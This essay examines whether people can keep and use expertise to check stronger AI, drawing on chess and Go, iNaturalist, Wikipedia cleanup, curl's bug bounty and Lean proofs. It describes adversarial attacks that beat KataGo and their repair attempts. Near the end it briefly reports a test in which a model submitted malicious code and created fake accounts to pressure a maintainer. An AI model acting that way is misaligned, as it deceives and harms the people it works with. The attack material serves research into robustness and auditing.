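Perhaps a hundred people are interested in the Apollo code, but millions play chess and Go, even though computers have long been better at both games. Players have kept their skills and probably improved them, often by learning from the programs. Some can even find mistakes in a program that would normally beat them easily, but in the best-known case they first learned where to look from another program.

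### How far ahead the machines are

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The comparable result in Go came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1. A year later it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, 3–0.

Chess programs have improved greatly since then. *PAWN* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 with a rating of 3692 and the original Stockfish with 2747, a gap so large that the older version would probably win none of 100 games against the newer one. No person has reached 2900, but programs are rated in games against each other, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones.

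The best human Go player can still beat a computer if he gets a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. He began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The time rules also favoured him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

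### Who still plays, and how well

People kept playing chess and Go after computers became stronger than them. In *8 years later* (2024), published on Google's blog, Lee Sedol recalls that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match against AlphaGo. Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many of their owners rarely play. Japan has been losing Go players for decades, but the decline began long before AlphaGo.

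*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi (Japanese chess), suggests that the spread of AI led players to retire from competition earlier. A community can therefore lose its most experienced members sooner, even if it stays large.

Elite chess players have improved. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared their moves from 1985 to 2021 with the recommendations of strong programs. The players' decisions improved fairly steadily, with no clear jump when programs based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Young players also reach the top faster. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 and a half in 1958, and the record is now 12 years and 4 months. Programs probably helped, but so did the internet, which gave children everywhere access to strong opponents and millions of recorded games.

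It is harder to tell whether ordinary players have improved, because chess ratings are relative. A player rated R₁ facing one rated R₂ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76. Ratings rise when players score above expectation and fall when they score below it. Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's rating changes.

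Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, used draws to test whether chess players had improved together, since draws are more common between stronger players. In 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023, draws rose from about 24% of games before the pandemic to 28% afterwards, while ratings hardly changed. Players rated 2000 drew about as often after the pandemic as players rated 2144 had before it. The researchers attribute the rise to the much stronger free programs that appeared in autumn 2020, but they had no record of the moves, so they could not confirm that people were playing better.

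A community of auditors that only ranked its members against each other would have the same problem, because the rankings could look fine while everyone got worse. It would need a fixed standard, such as a set of planted errors that stays secret and comparable from year to year.

### Learning from the machine or copying it

Go offers better evidence, because researchers have examined the moves themselves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two estimates counted as a better decision.

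The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, new moves were usually worse than familiar ones, by 0.61 points on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

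- They set aside every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the answers. These moves had also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Those replies had improved as well.

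Together, these tests make it unlikely that players improved through memorisation alone. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment that gives further evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players who had no access to the new programs during their military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

However, the study used KataGo to score players who had trained with KataGo or similar programs. If the programs misjudge a type of position and players adopt the same mistake, the players' scores go up. The study shows that professionals now play more as the programs recommend, which is nearly always better Go, but it can't show whether they would notice when the programs are wrong.

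*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that today's professionals leave more of the board unresolved than earlier ones did. The researchers measured how much the fate of one group of stones depended on the others by adding a stone at random and seeing which groups' prospects changed together in KataGo's estimates. Since 2016, professionals have played positions almost as entangled as those in games between strong programs. But people still make more errors as unsettled fights accumulate, so they have adopted the style without fully mastering it. The trend began around 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation.

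A forum post, towforce's *Article* (2026), quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that even top professionals don't understand all of AI's moves. Lee Sedol told the magazine that copying from an "answer key" is no longer art. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's over 37% of the time. This may not indicate copying, since the rate is no higher than the 40% that Shin and colleagues found across seven decades of professional play, though they counted only the first 60 moves of each game.

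Shin Jin-seo used both memory and skill in his match against KataGo. Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match for *go lives*. In the second game, Shin steered into a long and notoriously difficult corner sequence and played it perfectly, using answers he had learned from KataGo beforehand. The sequence filled space where KataGo could have caught up. After that, he had to fight and defend his lead without memorized answers.

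Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did but was worse at judging the positions they led to. Shin might see two sequences that both left him ahead by eight or nine points and not know which was better, whereas KataGo judges such positions very accurately. This is only one teacher's opinion, but it is discouraging for auditors, who often have to choose between two pieces of work that both look sound.

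Training with the same few programs may also make players more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI has advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) attributes less of this loss to AI. In 118,348 games going back to 1600, Beheim found that AI had disrupted players' opening moves only modestly and briefly. Openings have become less varied, but over the same period many small groups of players have merged into a few large ones. If these mergers reduced the variety, a community of auditors could lose its variety of viewpoints just by having everyone talk in the same place.

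### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Players usually learn from a program by asking it about a particular move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract ideas that people hadn't known to ask about. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

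When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the activity inside its neural network at each step. They then searched for a *concept*, which they defined as a direction in that activity, written as a list of numbers v. At every step, v had to score the preferred continuation at least as high as the rejected ones:

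v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and rejected continuations. Many directions might satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most of the numbers to zero, which leaves a simpler concept.

Most of the concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games accounted for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

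Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts without having them named or explained. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
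| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move.

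The group's success rate rose from 25% to 47%, an impressive gain for players already among the best in history. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may just have started looking for stranger moves.

A larger limitation for auditing is that the researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so a grandmaster who found a better move would have lost a point. The experiment shows that experts can learn to agree with a stronger machine, possibly for good reasons. To test whether they could audit it, researchers would have to include positions where AlphaZero was wrong and see whether the training made the grandmasters better or worse at objecting.

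Many players would struggle to use a chess program's answer even when it is correct. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that a program may rate a position as winning only because it can find a long series of precise moves. A player who can't find those moves may do better with a plan the program ranks lower.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates closed loops of stones. The program sets up a small group, gets KataGo to surround it with a loop, and then surrounds the loop. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all of it at once.

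Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the trick and learned to do it by hand. He beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, at settings that top professionals can't normally beat. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it once after giving it a nine-stone head start. News outlets reported his wins in early 2023.

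The attacking program played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, so an auditor doesn't have to be better than the machine overall to expose a serious mistake. But Pelrine relied on another program to find the weakness first, as the judge of an AI debate does. Go players had trained for years with programs that had this weakness before it became widely known.

Ordinary players contributed once they knew what to look for. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on examples of the trap in December 2022, and online players then found more versions for him to add. Morse says enthusiasts still collect positions KataGo misjudges so it can train on them. These enthusiasts are a practice community auditing a stronger machine, and they can prove they are right by playing the position out.

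Repairing the weakness has been much harder than showing that it exists. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each. These are the new attackers' results when the defending program could examine 65,536 possible continuations before each move, about a thousand times what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level:

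| Repair | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Extra training on examples of the trap (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. An expert could also carry out some of the new attacks by hand. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the second row when that program examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

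A different attacker exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 continuations per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their tests stop at May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable today's KataGo is. Shin Jin-seo's victories don't show this either, because he had a head start and, by Morse's account, didn't use the trap.

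### Why games are easier to audit than most work

Pelrine didn't have to persuade anyone that KataGo had made a mistake, because the rules determine who has won. The rules also never change, and players learn the result within hours. Ratings help them find opponents at their own level, and they can use a free program to find most of their mistakes as soon as the game ends. Few fields come closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. If people could not keep their expertise in chess and Go, they would be unlikely to keep it in contract law or software.

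Most professional work, unlike a game of chess or Go, doesn't end in a clear win or loss. A bad clause in a contract may never matter because the parties never fall out, and a sound contract can still end in a lawsuit. An amateur who disagrees with a much stronger AI about such work therefore can't settle the matter by seeing how things turn out. The amateur will usually be wrong, so an organisation has good reason to ignore amateurs' objections, including the few that are right.

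Chess and Go players deal with most such disagreements by asking another program. That works well for improving their play, but it is a weak way to audit AI because the person only passes on the second program's opinion. The second program may also share the first one's mistakes. Wang's attacker trained against KataGo, but the same trap worked against several other leading programs, including two commercial ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because developers train all of these programs by having each one play against itself. Someone who checked KataGo's judgement of a ring against Leela Zero's might have found that the two programs agreed when both were wrong.

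### Catching players who use engines

Some people audit chess games for a living, but they look for cheating rather than bad moves. Anyone with a phone can now get better advice than a world champion could give, so the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and the large chess websites have to work out which players are using it.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo, developed the statistical method that FIDE relies on. A program analyses every position in a player's games. Regan's model then predicts how often someone with the player's rating would choose the move the program rates highest, and how large their mistakes would be. The *z-score* is the difference between the player's actual and predicted results, divided by the normal variation.

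An honest player would reach a z-score of 3 by luck in about one in 740 performances, so an organisation that screened 100,000 honest performances would flag about 135 of them. FIDE therefore requires a higher score when it has no other evidence of cheating.

Strong players can supply some of that evidence by reading the games. Matching the program by recapturing a piece is normal, but a player looks more suspicious if they find a strange move at the critical moment, spend no longer on it than on an obvious one, and can't explain it afterwards. Expert reading matters most when someone cheats only once or twice in a game, which can be enough for a grandmaster to win but may barely change the statistics. Websites can also check whether a player kept switching to another window before making good moves.

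The methods worked together in the case of Igors Rausis, a grandmaster whose rating climbed to nearly 2700 in his late fifties, when most players decline. FIDE's investigators already suspected him when a photograph showed him using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in July 2019. He admitted cheating, and FIDE banned him for six years.

Expert impressions alone are much less reliable. After losing to Hans Niemann in September 2022, world champion Magnus Carlsen suspected him of cheating, partly because Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused. Niemann had admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person, and neither Regan nor FIDE's investigators found statistical evidence that he had. In 1997, Kasparov made the opposite accusation, that humans had helped a computer, but nobody ever proved it. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can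 Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Deep Blue's sophisticated play in the second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and he stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years.

Organisations could divide the work of auditing AI in the same way, using statistics to choose which work experts should read closely. But Regan's model depends on millions of games by people of known strength, and on programs that can accurately rate almost any move. Companies have no comparable record of how often reviewers at each skill level miss a fault in payment code, so they would first have to compile one.

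## Volunteers who check AI output on iNaturalist, Wikipedia and open-source projects

Volunteers on Wikipedia, in open-source software and on iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, check AI output that many other people rely on. Far more depends on their checks than on a Go enthusiast finding a position that KataGo misjudges. They can check well when they can compare a claim with its source or run the code. But AI produces material faster than they can check it, and several of the rules they have adopted let them avoid checking it at all.

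### Amateurs who name new species

Amateurs hold much of the expertise in taxonomy, the science of describing and naming species. Fontaine, van Achterberg and colleagues (2012), in *New Species in the Old World*, studied 5,881 animal species described from Europe between 1998 and 2007. Of the 1,000 describers whose status they established, 43% were professionals, meaning people paid to do taxonomy or students of it. Non-professionals described more than 60% of the new species. About one in five non-professionals was a retired taxonomist, so most were not continuing an old job.

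Taxonomists also review each other's work. If one of them concludes that two named species are the same, one of the names drops out of use. Fontaine and colleagues knew whether a professional had made the correction in 1,186 of these cases, and non-professionals had made 54% of them. This is fairly direct evidence that amateurs judge other people's specialist work, though it doesn't show how often they were right.

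Amateur taxonomists still depend on institutions for museum specimens and scientific literature. DNA analysis is mostly too expensive for them, and some lack the academic training to interpret it.

The study also shows how a loss of expertise can go unnoticed. Taxonomists now describe fewer new European flatworm species than they used to. They may have found nearly all the species, or too few people may be left who would recognise a new one. A company whose auditors reported fewer and fewer errors would also struggle to tell whether its AI had improved or its auditors had got worse.

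### How iNaturalist checks identifications

When an iNaturalist user uploads a photograph of a plant or animal, image-recognition software suggests what it might be. The user can accept a suggestion or enter something else, and other users add their own identifications. The record becomes "Research Grade" once it has details such as a date and place, and once at least two people and more than two-thirds of those who identified it agree on the species.

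On iNaturalist, the person who took the photograph counts as one of the two people who must agree on an identification. If they accept the software's suggestion and one other person clicks to agree, the suggestion can become research data without anyone identifying the species independently. This is an indirect form of automation bias, because the second person is agreeing with what looks like a human opinion.

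iNaturalist has measured its accuracy by asking selected users, called validators, to identify samples of records again. The first experiment, which iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* describes, gave the figure in its title. In the second, 97% of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79% of records that still needed identification, according to iNaturalist (2024). The third used 10,000 records and more than 2,750 validators, and iNaturalist (2024) again reported 95%. So did iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

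These results are impressive for a site that anyone can join, but the experiments had no independent way to confirm the species, so iNaturalist assumed that the validators were right. The validators were also users of the site and could normally see the earlier identifications, so they may have been swayed by the same suggestions. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a reassuring outside check, in which 50 experts examined plant records from three national parks and found that 97% of the Research Grade ones were accurate.

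Accuracy also depends on what people are identifying. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* discusses an earlier experiment in which only about 85% of Research Grade records were correct, ranging from 91% for birds to 65% for the least accurately identified group. A community of AI auditors could likewise be accurate overall but often wrong on one type of work.

The first of the 2024 experiments found 13 incorrect Research Grade records. Eight named the wrong species or group, and three were more precise than the validators thought the evidence allowed. The second kind of mistake could come from accepting software's species name when a photograph only supports a broader group, but overconfident naturalists could also make it on their own.

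iNaturalist's image recognition software learns from the community's identifications. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* explains that iNaturalist also tests the software against those identifications rather than an expert standard. If users confirm one of the software's mistakes often enough, the next version could repeat the mistake and pass the test. Go researchers have a similar problem when they use KataGo to score players who trained with it.

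People are also less likely to look at a record again once it is Research Grade. When iNaturalist asked for volunteers, it acknowledged that some identifiers avoid adding another agreement because they don't want a reputation for "piling on". iNaturalist could measure how often people simply confirm the software's suggestion by hiding it and all earlier identifications from a random group of identifiers, then comparing their answers with everyone else's.

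Many iNaturalist users value the site because people vouch for its identifications. In June 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to build tools that identify species with generative AI, according to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*. Users worried about the environmental cost, the reliability of the results and the effect on volunteers. One user, in the forum thread *What is this*, called the site "a source of truth" and feared that generative AI would fill it with plausible but baseless information. These users already worked alongside image recognition, so they were not objecting to all AI. Volunteers had created much of the value of iNaturalist's data but had not chosen the grant, and some users also questioned how iNaturalist had made the decision.

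### Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia

Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped write about 5% of some 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. The volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup, which began in December 2023, try to find AI-written text and repair or remove it. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with the project's co-founder Ellia Lebleu, describes how their methods have changed. At first they looked for phrases ChatGPT often used, such as "stands as a testament". By 2025 they relied more on structural habits, such as constantly listing things in threes, which are weak evidence individually but stronger together. They also check an editor's activity, because someone who posts five long articles in five minutes probably didn't write them.

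People can become very good at recognising AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and AI wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing did little better than guessing, flagging 57% of the AI articles and about half of the human ones as AI-written. They were nonetheless confident in their answers.

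The researchers had also found one reader who edited AI text every day and was almost always right, so they recruited four more with similar experience. The five readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were correct. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram, a commercial product, did about as well.

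One of the five did much worse on articles by o1-pro, a model that came out during the study:

| Who wrote the AI articles | AI articles caught by majority vote | AI articles caught by the weakest reader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 93% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, with instructions to avoid the readers' known clues | 100% | 0% |

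This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used both. The group still did well because its members looked for different things. One noticed that the AI kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and another noticed stiff quotations. A community of auditors would benefit from the same variety and need to retest its members whenever a new model came out. The models in the study are now old, so these five readers might do worse today.

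Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from finding errors. Russell and colleagues did not study whether the articles were accurate, and their readers could recognise AI writing without knowing anything about the subject. An article in obvious chatbot style may be entirely correct, and an editor who relies on style may miss a well-disguised article that is wrong throughout. Editors can still use style to choose what to check first, which is the skill a busy code reviewer needs when choosing among forty changes. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns editors not to treat the signs as the problem to be fixed. Tidying the prose would leave any errors in place and make them harder to find.

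### Checking claims against their sources

To find the errors, volunteers have to read the sources an article cites. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its German and French sources were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different creature. The Signpost's *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (2026) gives stranger examples, including a study of rat livers cited in a list of Disney television films. According to the piece, this happens because chatbots have learned that good Wikipedia articles contain links to medical papers, but not what the links are for.

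Most errors in AI-written Wikipedia articles are hard to spot. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes what Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, found in 2025. It ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited a real and relevant source for a claim it did not contain.

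Most of the edits that staff eventually removed had seemed acceptable at first glance. Repairing the articles took far longer than writing them probably had. But staff reviewed only the flagged articles, so the study can't show how often articles that new editors write themselves would fail the same check.

Wiki Education treats a flag from the AI detector Pangram as a reason to check the sources, not as proof of AI use. Pangram flagged none of the students' work written before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that it raises few false alarms on ordinary articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) says the organisation has no good way to find out what Pangram misses. It also describes plans for an exercise in which new editors try to verify passages that Pangram flagged in earlier students' work. This would be close to deliberate practice if somebody told the editors afterwards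 which errors they had missed.

Checking a claim against its source is one of the most promising kinds of audit for amateurs because it takes more patience than expertise, at least when the source is free and in a language the volunteer reads. AI is also still bad at citing sources. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, as saying in September 2026 that AI "usually completely breaks down" when connecting a specific claim to a specific source.

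The check fails if the source is unreliable. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia had traced more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites whose content was largely AI-generated. A volunteer could open one of these references, find the claim made in the Wikipedia article, and approve something no person had verified. To catch this, volunteers have to know which publications to trust, which takes longer to learn than matching a claim to its source.

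### Rules that save editors' time

Wikipedia's editors usually spend seven days discussing whether to delete an article. In August 2025 they agreed to let administrators delete some AI-written articles without discussion. According to one explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, being able to produce bogus content quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it "just as quickly".

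The rule requires clear evidence that nobody reviewed the text before submitting it. A suspicious style or a high detector score isn't enough. According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, administrators look for nonsensical citations, references that don't exist, and remarks addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!" An administrator can confirm these errors in a minute, so the rule works best against careless contributors. It wouldn't catch most of the unsupported claims that Wiki Education found.

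Editors then restricted AI more broadly. A November 2025 guideline told people not to use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). In March 2026, more than 40 editors discussed a stronger version and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing and to help translate articles from other Wikipedias.

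Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also lets anyone undo a person's edits without reviewing them, once editors have established that the person has a history of using AI. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check it against its sources. This saves a great deal of time, because volunteers no longer have to prove that each sentence is wrong. The rule also discards some sound work, which editors accept to keep their workload manageable. A company might accept the same loss for a minor software change, but not if the AI had written most of its code.

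Warning contributors about AI text also leaves volunteers with less of it to check. From autumn 2025, Wiki Education automatically emailed participants when Pangram flagged their text. Only 5% later had text flagged in live articles, compared with the 25% or so that the organisation had expected from the earlier trend. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot.

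### Security reports at curl

A great many devices and applications use the open-source program curl to transfer data over the internet. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in curl. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. He hoped this would reduce what he called "terror reporting".

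AI had made it easy to write a detailed report of a flaw that didn't exist. Curl's security team had to examine the code for each report, because a real flaw could endanger everyone who used the program. According to LWN, Stenberg's first attempts to stop these reports did not work well enough. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly worked better.

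Rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to the curl project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg hoped that people would keep reporting real flaws without payment, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Any organisation that pays amateur auditors for each error they find risks creating the same incentive. To avoid this, it would have to penalise false alarms too, or pay for accurate verdicts on a mixture of sound and faulty work.

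AI also helped curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May 2026 he described an analysis of curl by Anthropic's newest model at the time, which flagged five suspected vulnerabilities. Curl's team confirmed one. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and the fifth was a bug with no security risk.

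People who know curl well can manage to sort one real vulnerability from four other reports, and the AI had saved them the much longer job of searching for it. They needed to know what curl was meant to do, just as Mike Stewart needed to know the rest of the Apollo software to correct the claims about its bug. The curl case shows that a small group of experts can check AI reports about its own code. It doesn't show that the group would keep its expertise if programming jobs disappeared, because many open-source maintainers are also professional programmers.

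### Workload, choice and authority

Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. AI weakens that arrangement because a contribution can now take seconds to write and hours to check. One Wikipedia reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and by March 2026 reports about AI use were overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. People who volunteer for pleasure can easily stop, though these accounts don't show how many have. Volunteers in formal mathematics have some protection, since a computer checks every step of a proof before they look at it.

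Volunteers also choose what to work on. *Insects of French Guiana* counted recent additions to the territory's list of known insects, including new species and first sightings. Non-professionals made 65% of them overall. They made 407 of the 624 additions among beetles and 64 of the 73 among butterflies and moths, which are popular with collectors, but only five of 39 among three less popular groups. In Europe, Fontaine and colleagues found that non-professionals had described more than half of the new fly species, so amateurs don't always neglect unglamorous subjects. Still, people will audit insurance forms or payment code without pay only if they find it interesting, and the volunteers who learned an obsolete programming language did so to work on code from the Moon landings rather than a bank's code.

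Wikipedia's editors can act on their judgements by deleting an article, and curl's maintainers can do so by closing a report. Some of the articles that Wiki Education proposed for deletion stayed up, though, because other editors objected. Communities that give volunteers this authority also need an appeals process. In a forum discussion, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says that others wrongly accused him of adding AI text and that his formal complaints failed. This is only his account, but false accusations do harm if they drive away experienced volunteers. Outsiders who audited a company's AI would have too little authority, because the company could ignore them.

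Communities that anyone can join are also exposed to manipulation. Ross points out that promoting a product on Wikipedia used to take effort, because the text had to be written in a neutral, encyclopedic tone, but AI can now write that way at scale. Even obscure articles have become targets, because chatbots quickly pick up changes to Wikipedia. AI agents may also put pressure on volunteers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

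Fake accounts are particularly dangerous where a community decides by counting votes. Two fake accounts could give an iNaturalist record Research Grade, and Stenberg's bans failed because new accounts were easy to open. A community of auditors would have to confirm that its members were separate people, and could require each member to pass a test with planted errors before their verdicts counted. It would need to supervise the test so that members couldn't have an AI take it for them.

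## How the Lean community checks mathematical proofs found by AI

Mathematicians who use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check far more than Wikipedia's volunteers, who can check only what they have time to read. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof. In November 2026 the mathematicians took a day to confirm a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI. People still had to judge whether the computer had checked the right claim, but they needed to read only about twenty lines to do so. The method works only if someone can state the intended result exactly, which is much harder in most other kinds of work.

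### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, a mathematician writes definitions, a precise statement in those terms, and a proof. The proof can rely on earlier theorems and on a few basic assumptions, or *axioms*. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, then checks that each step follows from what came before and rejects the proof if any step fails. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. It has 2.5 million lines, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

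Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The definition and the statement might look like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ k : ℕ, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

def HasPrimeFactor : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → ∃ p : ℕ, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

Under the definition, n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and n divides it. The proof of the statement uses the smallest divisor of n above 1. This divisor must be prime, because any smaller number above 1 that divided it would also divide n.

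Now suppose the author forgets to write "1 < n ∧" in the definition. No whole number lies between 1 and 1, so 1 now counts as prime. Since 1 divides everything, the author can offer it as the prime factor every time. The kernel rightly accepts this proof, but it shows only that 1 divides every number. The statement looks the same as before, so a reviewer would have to read the definition to find the mistake.

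Some mistakes are less dangerous because they make the statement impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version that doesn't exclude 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any proof of it. Reviewers have to worry more about mistakes that leave a statement true but too easy to prove.

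### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

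The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their verdict rests on four checks:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
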